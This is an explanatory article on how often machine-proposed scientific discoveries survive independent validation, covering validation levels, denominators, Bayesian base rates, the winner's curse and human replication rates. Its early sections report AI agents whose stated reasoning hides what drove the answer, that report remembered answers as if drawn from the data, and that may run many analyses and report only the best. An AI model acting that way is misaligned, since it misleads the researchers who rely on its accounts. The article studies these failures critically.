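# How often machine-proposed scientific discoveries survive independent validation, and how to check them

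## What it means for a machine-proposed discovery to survive validation

A machine proposal is a specific, testable scientific claim that comes mainly from a computer system, which either generated it or picked it from a large pool of candidates. The practice dates back to about 1965, when Feigenbaum, Lederberg and Djerassi developed DENDRAL, a program that inferred a molecule's structure from its mass spectrum (a record of the masses of the pieces the molecule breaks into). DENDRAL listed candidate structures and eliminated those that did not fit the spectrum.

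A machine-proposed discovery may now be a molecule that is claimed to bind a certain protein, and so might work as a drug, or an arrangement of atoms that is claimed to form a stable crystal. Research agents, which are language models that run code and use other tools in a loop, produce hypotheses, such as that a drug for one disease will slow another. They also produce finished data analyses, such as the finding that a particular gene marks a particular type of cell. Language models now produce hundreds of proofs of theorems as well. These claims are very different, but somebody has to decide whether to believe each one, and usually can't do so by following the reasoning.

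### Why the reasoning is hard to audit

DENDRAL worked by explicit rules, so a chemist could inspect every inference. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with today's agents, whose behaviour comes from statistical patterns that are learned in training and can't be read as a list of rules.

Language models do write out reasons in ordinary prose, and it is tempting to treat the prose as the missing record. But the written reasons need not be the ones that produced the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers planted a hint in the question: models frequently answered on the basis of the hint and left it out of their stated reasoning. (It also cites work finding that the written reasoning is more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer at all,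 so this is a matter of degree.)

Something similar happens with current models in data analysis. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude models on 18 questions about single-cell data, which record how active each gene is in each of many individual cells. The agents answered 95% correctly with the data files and 83% correctly without them. Zhang and Li then edited the files in two ways, one that removed the evidence for the right answer and one that made the evidence point to a different option. Only 41% of runs gave the right answer on the original data and responded properly to both edits.

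In one run, Zhang and Li deleted the gene PECAM1 from the data and asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent's output noted that PECAM1 was missing but gave it anyway, as "the only option left". The benchmark scored this as fully correct because PECAM1 is the right answer, even though it didn't come from the data. Most runs that kept the old answer after the evidence was reversed never mentioned a conflict, although a human biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts the textbook. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes on ten of the tasks, the share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, which suggests that remembered biology had been overriding the data in some runs.

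A more careful reader of the transcript might have caught this in the PECAM1 case, but careful reading is not enough in general. Zhang and Li argue that two agents can behave identically on the original file, step for step, and still differ on an edited one, so someone who has only the original run cannot tell them apart.

Older models did badly on a related measure. Ríos-García and colleagues ran agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b more than 25,000 times, and found that in 68% of the traces the agent gathered a result and then didn't use it. A language model labelled the traces, so the figure is rough, and newer models may do better.

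The volume of machine-written papers is another difficulty. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers written by an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results. According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), the general problem is that generating a plausible paper now takes little effort, while checking one still takes a lot, partly because prose compresses many steps of reasoning into a story.

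OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, though, a language in which a computer can check each step. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't need to know how the model found the proof. Philosophers of science would say that the model belongs to the "context of discovery", where ideas come from, and Lean to the "context of justification", where people establish whether the ideas are right. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, uses this old distinction to argue that an opaque model can still lead scientists to well-justified breakthroughs. That seems right, but it puts all the weight on the justification. (The origin of a claim still bears on how likely it was before anyone tested it, which is the subject of the next section.)

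### Levels of validation

Validation means testing a proposal against evidence that was not used to produce it. Validation is independent when the testers also did not make the proposal, have no stake in it, and use their own data or samples.

A second AI model that agrees with the first brings no new evidence, and *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) states that agreement among models is not independent verification. A system's checks on itself don't help much either. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 working research systems, mostly for computing research, and classed nine as running a full loop of proposing and testing without a person. Seven of the nine only re-ran their own procedures mechanically. The one system with an externally validated test inside its loop predated language-model agents.

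Tests come in levels, and each level can expose errors that the previous one missed. Suppose a model generates 10,000 drug molecules that should block an enzyme involved in a kidney disease. Chemists select the 100 that look best and manage to make and test ten, including one called K7.

1. The analysis can be rerun. A colleague takes the team's code and data and gets the same ranking, with K7 near the top. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves the word "reproducibility" for this. It catches bugs and lost files, but a bad model will reproduce its bad ranking perfectly. Even this level is often out of reach for outsiders: Ding and colleagues found that 83% of their 24 systems came with code, and only 38% with the random seeds or run records that someone would need to repeat a particular run.

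2. The result holds on new data. The team tries the model on molecules that another laboratory measured after the model's training had ended, and it still separates those that block the enzyme from those that don't. This guards against leakage, where information about the answers reaches a model during training and makes it look more accurate than it is. For K7 the evidence is indirect, since what the team has tested is the model. For a claim about data, such as the one about PECAM1, a new dataset would test the claim itself. The National Academies use "replicability" for consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data.

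3. A first experiment succeeds. The chemists make K7 and add it to a solution in which the working enzyme produces a fluorescent glow. The glow fades. K7 is now a hit, meaning that it has passed a first, cheap test. Unfortunately a molecule that absorbs the light, or that forms clumps which trap the enzyme, would make the glow fade too.

4. An orthogonal test agrees. "Orthogonal" means that the second test works by a different physical or logical principle and so does not share the first one's errors. The team fixes the enzyme to a sensor that detects binding without any fluorescent dye, and K7 sticks to it in the way a real blocker should. K7 is now a confirmed hit.

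5. An outside group repeats it. A laboratory with nothing to gain makes its own K7, buys its own enzyme and gets a similar result. This rules out an impurity in the original batch, or some habit of the original team that nobody wrote down.

6. The thing works in use. For a drug this means that patients get better.

For a drug, the last level takes by far the longest. After studies in cells and animals, the drug enters clinical trials, which normally have three phases before approval. In Phase I, researchers give the drug to a small number of people, often healthy volunteers, to find safe doses. In Phase II, they give it to patients, typically dozens to a few hundred, to look for a first sign that it works and to settle the dose. In Phase III, they compare it with a placebo or the existing treatment, often in hundreds to thousands of patients, to establish whether the benefit is real and outweighs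 the harm.

The levels apply differently to other kinds of proposal. A robot can search for a new liquid battery electrolyte with high conductivity, but the test in use is a working battery cell. For a theorem, a proof checker covers several levels at once.

People also disagree about which level counts as "confirmed". *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of laboratories in which software chooses or runs the experiments, accepts an independent preparation, an orthogonal test, a condition held back from the search, or a separate laboratory. By that standard, K7 is confirmed once the sensor agrees with the glow, though independent validation still requires the outside laboratory.

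### True, new and useful

Suppose K7 gets through phase I but fails in phase II because blocking the enzyme does very little for the kidneys. The original claim, that K7 blocks the enzyme, is still true, and only the hope that this would treat the disease has failed. If instead K7 cures the disease, but a lawyer then finds the same molecule in a patent from 1994, the claim is true and useful but not new.

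These are separate questions, and a test of one says very little about the others. Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists, applied all three to crystals that Google's GNoME system had predicted. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) they ask whether a compound is credible (could anyone make it?), novel (is it more than a trivial extension of a known compound?) and useful. They found examples that fail each test:

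- TbSmF₃₀ is hard to believe in. Its predicted structure contains large numbers of loose fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride compound does.
- K₃Nd(AsO₄)₂ is credible enough, but it is nearly identical in structure to a phosphate that chemists already know.
- The compounds of actinium have no practical use as materials. Actinium is intensely radioactive, and a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of its longest-lived form.

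Cheetham and Seshadri found "scant evidence" of compounds that pass all three tests, though they welcomed the method as promising. They looked at the first 250 entries of one list and ten random entries from a much larger one, so their finding is an expert spot check, not a survival rate.

A success is better evidence of a model's ability when the proposal is new. If a model proposes a molecule that was in its training data, a positive test confirms the old result but gives little reason to trust the model's next proposal. Claims of novelty can also be narrower than they first appear. A-Lab is a robotic laboratory for making predicted materials, and Xu and colleagues report that the 2026 correction to its original paper narrowed "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform.

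Checking for novelty takes a deliberate search. In an earlier study, experts scored a shuffled mix of human and AI research ideas for novelty, with no reason to suspect copying. Under different instructions, the experts in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025) read 50 AI-written research documents, presumed plagiarism and searched for the sources. Ideas that seem novel may also turn out weak. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a finding by Si and colleagues that scores for AI-generated ideas fell more than scores for human ideas after researchers carried them out.

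### The choice of denominator

If seven of the ten molecules in the project that produced K7 passed both the glow test and the sensor test, how well did the machine do?

| Denominator | Number | Confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules tested | 10 | 7 | 70% |
| Molecules selected | 100 | 7 | 7% |
| Molecules generated | 10,000 | 7 | 0.07% |

All three rates are correct. The 70% is the survival rate, the number confirmed divided by the number tested. The 0.07% is the yield per proposal, the number confirmed divided by the number generated. Nobody tested 9,990 of the molecules, and some of them may well work, so the yield does not imply a failure rate of 99.93%. The 7% mostly reflects how many of the selected molecules the chemists could make.

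Which figure matters depends on the decision. Someone with a molecule that chemists have already selected and made in the same way needs the survival rate. Someone paying for the whole project also needs the numbers of molecules selected and generated. Applying the 70% to a molecule straight from the generator is a serious error, and an easy one to make because press releases seldom state the denominator.

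Even when the denominator is "tested", the survival rate can vary a lot with the standard of confirmation, so a report should state that standard next to the rate. If nine of the ten molecules had passed the glow test, a team that stopped there would report 90%. If the outside laboratory then confirmed only four, the rate would be 40%. The rate also depends on what counts as a test. Suppose the chemists had started on twelve molecules and two had decomposed before anyone could take a reading. The rate could then be seven out of ten (70%) or seven out of twelve (58%). Xu and colleagues would report both the number of trials started and the number that gave a valid reading, counting a clear negative as valid. Because of chance, seven successes in a sample of only ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

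### Why published successes overstate survival

So far the imaginary team has reported all its results. Real teams often don't, which can greatly inflate the apparent success rate even if nobody behaves badly. Suppose 20 teams each test ten molecules, and each molecule has a 20% chance of holding up. About 40 of the 200 will hold up, and the five luckiest teams can expect about 18 of those between them. If those five publish and the other fifteen move on to other work, a reader who pools the published papers will find 18 successes in 50 tests, or 36% instead of the true 20%, even though every paper is accurate.

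The other distortion comes from the choice of what to test. K7's chemists chose 100 molecules out of 10,000, presumably favouring ones that looked easy to make and resembled known drugs. That was sensible, but it means the 70% reflects the chemists' choices as well as the model, and may not carry over to a less experienced team or to more unusual molecules. Computational results can be distorted in the same way, because an agent can run an analysis many times and keep the best run. Ding and colleagues list this selection after the fact among the reasons a machine-written paper may not contain a discovery.

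Two OpenAI releases from 2026 show why the number of attempts matters. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems, each with a proof in Lean. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without solving. The missing figure doesn't weaken the ten proofs, which a computer has checked, but without it nobody could use them to estimate the chance that the model would solve an eleventh problem. OpenAI did disclose the number of attempts for its October release, which TechSpot reports as about 4,000 problems, compared with 372 groups of results.

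Xu and colleagues recommend choosing the unit of success before collecting any data. The unit could be an attempted experiment, a valid reading or an independently confirmed claim. A team that chooses it afterwards can present the best result of a long search as if it were typical.

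## How to turn a base rate into a degree of belief

K7 has passed the glow test, and the chemists want to know how likely it is that K7 really blocks the enzyme. That depends on how good the test is and on the base rate, which is the share of molecules of this kind that are blockers. When the base rate is low, a proposal that passes can easily have only a 14% chance of being true, even if the test wrongly passes only 5% of false proposals. People often leave out the base rate, and may then conclude from the 5% that the chance is 95%.

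### The calculation for one test

Suppose that 1% of proposals are true. The test has 80% power, meaning it passes 80% of true proposals, and a 5% false-positive rate, meaning it passes 5% of false ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, 100 are true and 80 of those pass. The other 9,900 are false, and 495 of those pass. So 575 proposals pass, and 80 of them, or about 14%, are true. Statisticians call this share the positive predictive value.

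The arithmetic is quicker with odds. A chance of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, and Bayes' rule gives the odds after a pass:

posterior odds = prior odds × power / false-positive rate

Here the likelihood ratio is 80% divided by 5%, or 16, so the odds go from 1:99 to 16:99, which is a probability of 14% again. Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommended this form as simpler and more intuitive. It separates what the study contributes (the 16) from what people had reason to believe beforehand. With a likelihood ratio of 16, a pass makes a proposal more likely true than false only if the base rate was above about 6%. Pauker also pointed out that "more likely true than false" is often the wrong bar. If a disease is serious and the treatment fairly safe, a probability well below 50% may be enough to justify treatment.

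When the base rate is low, the false-positive rate matters much more than the power. Raising the power from 80% to a perfect 100% only moves the 14% to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5% moves it to 55%, even if the stricter test has a power of only 60%. (A program that checks proofs has a false-positive rate so close to zero that the base rate hardly matters for a proof that passes.)

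A failed test also changes the odds that a proposal is true, multiplying them by the share of true proposals that fail divided by the share of false ones that fail. Here that ratio is 20% / 95%, or about 0.21. A proposal that had a 70% chance of being true before it failed still has a chance of about one in three, so it may be worth testing again.

### A second test, and errors that two tests share

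If K7 passes a second test that is just as good and makes its errors independently of the first, the odds go up by another factor of 16, and the probability rises from 14% to 72%. A second test is therefore usually worth running, but the odds rise by the full factor of 16 only if the two tests' errors are independent.

Suppose the second test is another glow test with a slightly different dye. A molecule that clumps and traps the enzyme will probably produce a false positive in both. If half of the false proposals that passed the first test also pass the second, the second likelihood ratio is 80% / 50%, or 1.6, and the probability rises only to 21%. In the batch of 10,000, 64 true proposals pass both tests whether the errors are independent or shared. About 25 false proposals also pass both if the errors are independent, and about 248 do if they are shared.

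| Base rate | After one pass | After two independent passes | After two passes with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 21% |
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 74% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 96% |

Even if both tests have an accurately reported false-positive rate of 5%, using 5% for the second test can be wrong. The manufacturer will have measured that rate on ordinary inactive molecules, whereas the second test is applied only to inactive molecules that falsely tested positive on the first. The formula should use the second test's false-positive rate among those molecules, which someone has to measure or at least argue for. The same applies to two language models that review the same claim, since they may well have learned the same mistakes from the same text.

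### Ioannidis's argument about published research

The best-known use of this arithmetic is about human research. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, treated a whole scientific field as a batch of proposals and a statistically significant result as a pass. If R is the ratio of true to false hypotheses among those that the field tests, α is the false-positive rate (by convention 5%) and β is the share of true effects that a study misses, then

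positive predictive value = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

This is Bayes' rule again, with 1 − β as the power. Ioannidis then added bias, u, defined as the share of analyses that should not have produced a finding but which researchers report as findings anyway, for instance because they dropped some patients after seeing the data. In Pauker's odds form, bias changes the likelihood ratio to

(1 − β(1 − u)) / (α(1 − u) + u)

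With 80% power and a bias of 10%, the likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 5.7, which lowers the 14% in the running example to 5%.

Ioannidis put in assumed values for different kinds of research, which Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022), in *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, reprint:

| Kind of study | Power | Odds before the study | Bias | Findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
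| Well-run randomised trial of adequate size | 80% | 1:1 | 10% | 85% |
| Small but well-run early trial | 20% | 1:5 | 20% | 23% |
| Exploratory epidemiology of adequate size | 80% | 1:10 | 30% | 20% |
| Discovery research with massive testing | 20% | 1:1,000 | 80% | 0.1% |

The last row describes the case closest to a machine that proposes thousands of candidates. Ioannidis gives the example of a search through 100,000 gene variants for about ten that affect the risk of schizophrenia. With 60% power and no bias, a variant that just reaches significance has a 0.12% chance of being real. That is 12 times the chance before the study, but still far too low to act on.

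Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique that reused Ioannidis's title, agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect but called his proof partly circular, because the only kinds of study that reach a 50% probability of being true in his results are those that started at 50% or more. They attributed this partly to the formula treating every significant result as equally strong, though a p-value of 0.001 is far better evidence than one just under 0.05. They also blamed the bias term, which limits how credible any study can make a finding. In a reply, Ioannidis (2007) gave this limit as 1 − u/(R + u), where u is the bias and R is the prior odds, and concluded that bias must be lower than the prior odds before a finding can become more than 50% credible. At a base rate of 1% and a bias of 10%, even a study with perfect power and no chance errors couldn't raise a claim's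 probability above about 9%.

Goodman and Greenland seem right that this isn't a proof about the actual literature, because the answer depends on inputs Ioannidis assumed. But the ceiling looks more like a useful warning than a flaw. If one in ten false claims can get through because of how a team handles its data, a bigger study by the same team will not fix that.

They also disagreed about "hot" fields, where many teams study the same question. Ioannidis argued that findings in these fields are less likely to be true. Goodman and Greenland replied that extra teams add false positives but don't make each team's result less reliable. Both are correct, but they apply to different situations. If one team runs one test and it passes, the probability in the running example is 14%, however many other teams exist. If ten teams test the same claim and a reader learns only that at least one of them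 got a pass, the probability is 2.5%. An agent that runs ten analyses and reports only the best one puts its reader in much the same position.

Other researchers tried to measure the share of false findings instead of assuming the inputs. Jager and Leek (2014), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, used 5,322 p-values from the abstracts of medical journals and estimated that 14% of the significant results were false. According to Science News' *To make science better, watch out for statistical flaws*, the statisticians Benjamini and Hechtlinger thought 30% or higher was more realistic. Schimmack and Bartoš (2023), in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals*, improved the method and applied it only to clinical trials. They used the pattern of significant p-values to estimate how many non-significant tests had gone unpublished,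 then calculated the largest share of false positives that would fit the data. They estimated this maximum at 13%, with an interval from 8% to 21%.

This is often told as a refutation of Ioannidis, but the table above already has 15% of findings from good trials being false. The real dispute is about exploratory research, and leading journals' clinical trials say little about that. (Schimmack and Bartoš did find clear evidence that selective publication inflates the size of the reported effects.)

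Another objection is that sorting effects into "true" and "false" is too crude because they vary in size. Neves and colleagues repeated the analysis in simulations with continuous effect sizes, counting an effect as true if it exceeded a minimum size of interest. In most cases the share of true findings fell slightly. For the good randomised trial, it fell from 85% to between 76% and 84%, depending on the spread of effects. Most of the other scenarios stayed below 50%.

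*Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) calculates how likely a claim is to be true when at least three out of ten studies find the effect. If each study has 80% power, the probability is 90% at prior odds of 1:10 but below 1% at prior odds of 1:10,000. The calculation assumes that the studies are independent and unbiased, so shared errors would lower even the 90% figure.

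### Selection from a large pool

So far we have assumed that the machine's proposals are selected more or less at random. In practice, the machine ranks a huge pool of candidates and only the top ones are proposed, which changes the kind of error that matters.

Docking programs, for example, estimate how well a molecule would fit into a protein, and chemists now use them to rank libraries of billions of molecules that nobody has made yet. Most of the errors in the scores are modest, but a few molecules get a superb score only because of a flaw in the scoring method. *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries* (Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet, 2023) gives a simple example in which this happens to 0.001% of molecules. A library of one million then contains ten of these artefacts, which take up about ten places if the chemists test the top 100. A library of one billion contains 10,000, which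 is more than enough to fill all 100 places.

This happened when Lyu and colleagues docked 1.3 billion molecules against the sigma-2 receptor, a protein. For more than 98% of the top-ranked 100 molecules, the computer's model had a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. Such artefacts had almost disappeared below about rank 100,000. They are hard to catch in advance because they are too rare to show up in the small control runs people do before a big screen, and they differ from one protein to the next.

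Larger libraries can still give better results. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a library of 2.6 billion molecules yielded more potent molecules than one of 7 million, although the researchers tested only 34 from the smaller library. The problem comes from picking only the very top-ranked molecules. Lyu and colleagues simulated picking 20 molecules from each of five bands of the ranking, down to the millionth place, and for the larger libraries this cut the share of artefacts from 100% to between 25% and 50%. They also suggest rescoring the top-ranked molecules with a second program that has different weaknesses, which is again an orthogonal test.

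Ordinary random noise causes a milder version of the problem, often called the winner's curse. Each measured value is a true value plus an error, and the candidate with the highest measurement probably had a lucky error as well as a good true value. When someone measures it again, the luck doesn't repeat and the value shrinks towards the average. In the simplest model, the best estimate of the true value is

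average + s² / (s² + e²) × (measured value − average)

where s² is the variance of the true values and e² is the variance of the errors. If K7 dims the glow by 80%, the average molecule dims it by 20%, and the two variances are equal, the best guess for K7 is 50%. The chemists can estimate the fraction by measuring all the molecules twice, since it equals the correlation between the two rounds. This only deals with random noise. A molecule that absorbs the light will dim the glow every time, and no amount of repetition with the same test will expose it.

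Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on fresh questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. In a separate check with 16 questions, a shrinkage fraction like the one above brought the average estimate for the winners to within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5 points without it, though the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

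Medicine has the same problem. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (van Zwet, Schwab and Senn, 2020) analysed 23,747 randomised trial results from the Cochrane database of medical reviews and found that a barely significant estimate can be expected to overstate the true effect by a factor of 1.7.

A model with good average accuracy can also overrate its top candidate. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate and calibrated, and the analysts split their data to avoid fooling themselves. The option the model ranks highest is still worth nothing, because it lies in a region with very little training data. Machine proposals meant to be unlike anything known will often lie in such regions. It is safer to choose the candidate using the first measurement and then estimate how good it is using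 a fresh one.

### Better tests or more candidates

If the top of a ranking is only as good as the score, improving the score may help more than ranking more candidates. Scannell and Bosley (2016) calculated how much more in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists and biologists became much faster at making and testing molecules.

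In their model, each candidate has a test score and a final outcome, such as how well it would do in patients. Both follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is the test's "predictive validity". Candidates above a threshold on the test go forward, and those also above a threshold on the outcome are the real successes. Screening more candidates allows a stricter test threshold, because the team can keep a smaller share and still have enough.

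Suppose that 1% of candidates would succeed, the correlation is 0.5, and the team keeps the best one in 10,000. By Scannell and Bosley's equations, about 35% of the candidates it keeps will succeed. If the team screens ten times as many and keeps the best one in 100,000, the success rate rises to about 46%. If it still screens 10,000 but improves the correlation to 0.6, the rate rises to about 52%. Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates, though they think many drug researchers would regard a gain that small as indistinguishable from noise. When the correlation is very low, screening more candidates barely raises the success rate.

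Stacking up mediocre tests is a poor substitute as well. Scannell and Bosley compared several sequences of tests, assuming that 10% of candidates are good and that each test on its own would pass 10%:

| Correlation of each test with the outcome, and with the other tests | Tests in a row | Candidates screened per real success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 70 |

The single good test also left a higher share of real successes among the candidates that passed. With four tests in a row, that share was 91% at a correlation of 0.9 and 48% at 0.3. Adding a test can lower that share if the new test agrees closely with the old one but is only weakly related to the final outcome. Agreement with another test is therefore weak evidence that a test is good. *A Database for Large-Scale Docking and Experimental Results* describes machine-learning models that predicted docking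 scores very closely but could still fail to identify the molecules that actually bind.

The weak point is that nobody knows these correlations with any precision. To measure one, a company would have to give patients a large number of drugs that had failed the test. Scannell and Bosley accept that the estimates will be "educated guesses". Their explanation of the rising costs, that the best disease models led to cures and then fell out of use, is a hypothesis which the model makes plausible but doesn't test. For someone deciding where to spend money, though, the direction of the result is probably more important than the exact numbers. (The section on designing a verification programme deals with budgets.)

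### How much a short record can show

Base rates for machine proposals often come from a few cases. Suppose somebody tested 12 catalysts that a system proposed, and four worked. The observed survival rate is 33%, but 12 cases are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

The Wilson interval is a good way to show this. It contains every true rate under which the observed result would not be surprising, where "surprising" means more than z standard errors away. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With p as the observed rate and n as the number of cases:

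centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For four successes out of 12, the Wilson interval has a centre of 37% and a half-width of 24 points, so it runs from 14% to 61%. The textbook shortcut, p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable for small samples. If none of the 12 catalysts had worked, the shortcut would give an interval from 0% to 0%, which would wrongly rule out any chance of success. The Wilson interval would run from 0% to 24%.

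You can apply Bayes' rule to the whole interval. If a thirteenth catalyst passes a test with a likelihood ratio of 16, a base rate of 33% gives an 89% probability that it works, and the ends of the interval give 72% and 96%. That range may be enough to settle the decision. If it isn't, testing more of the system's proposals would help narrow it.

The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that the 12 cases are independent, so 12 near-copies of one catalyst would provide much less evidence. It also doesn't correct for errors in the test that produced the record. If 6% of a system's proposals pass a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, most of those passes are probably false. The share of true proposals is (6% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or about 1.3%, so using 6% as the base rate would overstate it by more than a factor of four.

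### Choosing a reference class

A new system has no record, so the base rate has to come from a reference class, a set of past proposals similar to the one being judged. There is no formula for choosing the class. Narrowing it makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them. For example, the previous version of the same model may have made only five proposals for the same family of enzymes, while the set of all molecules that any model has proposed is large but includes many that have little to do with the question.

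When choosing a base rate, matching the standard of confirmation and the point at which counting started is often more important than finding a similar model. In the K7 project, the same seven successes gave a rate of 70% or 0.07% depending on the denominator, and few differences between models are nearly that large. After that, it helps to match the type of claim and its distance from what is already known.

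When the narrow class is small, its success rate can be blended with that of the broad class. Suppose 10% of proposals in the broad class held up, and three of the new system's five did. One method is to treat the broad class as 20 earlier cases with two successes. Adding the new system's results gives five successes in 25 cases, or 20%. The choice of 20 is a judgement about how much systems in the class differ from each other. If they differ a lot, the broad class is a poorer guide and should count for less. Treating it as five cases would give 35%. If the decision changes between 20% and 35%, testing a few more proposals would be better than arguing about the weights.

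A stronger system can make an old base rate obsolete, and in AI this can happen within months. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database of AI attempts on the open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in which 1% to 2% succeeded. OpenAI's October 2026 release contained 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. At a 2% success rate, 4,000 attempts would produce about 80 successes, so luck can't explain the difference. The comparison is a good reason to distrust the old rate as a forecast for the newer model, but it doesn't establish that the new rate on Erdős problems is 9%, because the problems were different and a group of results is not the same unit as a solved Erdős problem.

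A small prospective test would give a better answer. Suppose the old rate is 2%, and someone gives the new system 20 fresh problems of the same kind, counts every attempt, and applies the old standard of success. If it solves five, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%, so the old rate is out of date. If it solves one, the interval runs from about 1% to 24%, and there is not yet good reason to drop the 2%. A higher score on a general benchmark is much weaker evidence for changing the rate, because the benchmark may have leaked into the training data or may measure something else.

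The reason the old proposals failed also matters. If the old model was bad at chemistry, a model that is better at it should do better, but a better blocker will still fail if blocking the enzyme doesn't help patients. A stronger system also doesn't improve the test, and if it has learned to search for whatever scores well, it may find more molecules that pass the test but don't work. Both the base rate and the false-positive rate would then need measuring again.

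## How often findings proposed by people replicate

A machine that is wrong half the time may still be no worse than a good journal, so a survival rate for machine proposals needs a human rate to compare it with. The best current figure comes from SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to assess published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. When its researchers repeated studies with new data, about half of the findings held up. (Older projects often call this "reproducibility", the word that the National Academies reserve for rerunning the same data.)

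### What the large projects found

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications of claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. For every claim, the original researchers had found an effect. Other researchers reviewed each replication plan in advance, and the typical replication had 99.6% power to detect an effect as large as the original.

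In 49% of the papers, the effect was again statistically significant and had the same pattern. In another 40% the effect was not significant, and in 10% it was significant in the opposite direction, which is more often than chance would produce. Counting each of the 274 claims separately gives a success rate of 55%. The rates by field ran from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but education had only 13 papers and the differences between fields could easily be due to chance. Teams started on only 198 of the 1,500 eligible papers, chosen largely by what they had the time and money to repeat, so these rates may not hold for the rest.

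The most famous older estimate comes from *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), which repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. It found significant results in 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the originals. SCORE's rate for psychology was higher, at 49%. It came from 58 papers in a wider range of journals and is probably the better guide to the field.

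Two smaller projects had higher success rates. One repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and the other repeated 18 laboratory experiments in economics. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (Kane and Kimmelman, 2021) gives the projects' success rates as 67% and 66%, respectively. With only 21 experiments, a rate of 67% is compatible with a true rate from about 45% to 83%, so it doesn't conflict with SCORE's result.

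Laboratory biology is closer to what drug-discovery systems do, and its replication record is worse. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, planned to repeat 193 experiments from high-impact papers and completed 50. A major obstacle was that the papers left out details a second laboratory would need. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, found that the data for calculating effect sizes were public for only four of the 193 experiments.

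The 50 completed experiments included 97 positive effects for which the original papers gave numbers and a significance test was possible. In the replications, 43% of these were significant in the same direction, compared with about 87% expected if the replications had been statistically consistent with the originals. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original paper.

Kane and Kimmelman counted whole studies instead, and classed eight of the 17 finished replications (47%) as successes. They also calculated a lower bound of 16%, or eight of the 50 studies originally planned, by counting every abandoned study as a failure. They suspect that laboratories with doubtful results were less willing to help, although the project's data showed no link between sharing materials and replicating successfully.

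Two drug companies reported much lower rates. Amgen reported that 11% of promising published findings held up in its laboratories, and Bayer reported 25%. Together the two reports have been cited more than 4,000 times, but Kane and Kimmelman point out that neither defined reproducibility, named the experiments or explained how the company had repeated them. Nobody outside the companies can check these numbers, so they should count for much less than those from the cancer biology project.

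Other biomedical findings have often failed to replicate too. In the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, more than 50 laboratories repeated experiments from Brazilian biomedical papers, and fewer than half of the results replicated. Errington and colleagues also describe an institute that retested more than 100 potential drugs for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Earlier research had reported that the drugs slowed the disease in mice, but the institute found that none did. Eight of the drugs went into clinical trials with thousands of participants and failed there too.

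These rates can be fairly compared only with those for machine proposals at the same stage. Each human claim had already passed a statistical test and peer review, so it is more like K7 after its first tests than one of the generator's 10,000 untested molecules. Nobody records the hunches that scientists drop, so we can't calculate a human yield per proposal to compare with the machine's 0.07%.

### Why one project gives several rates

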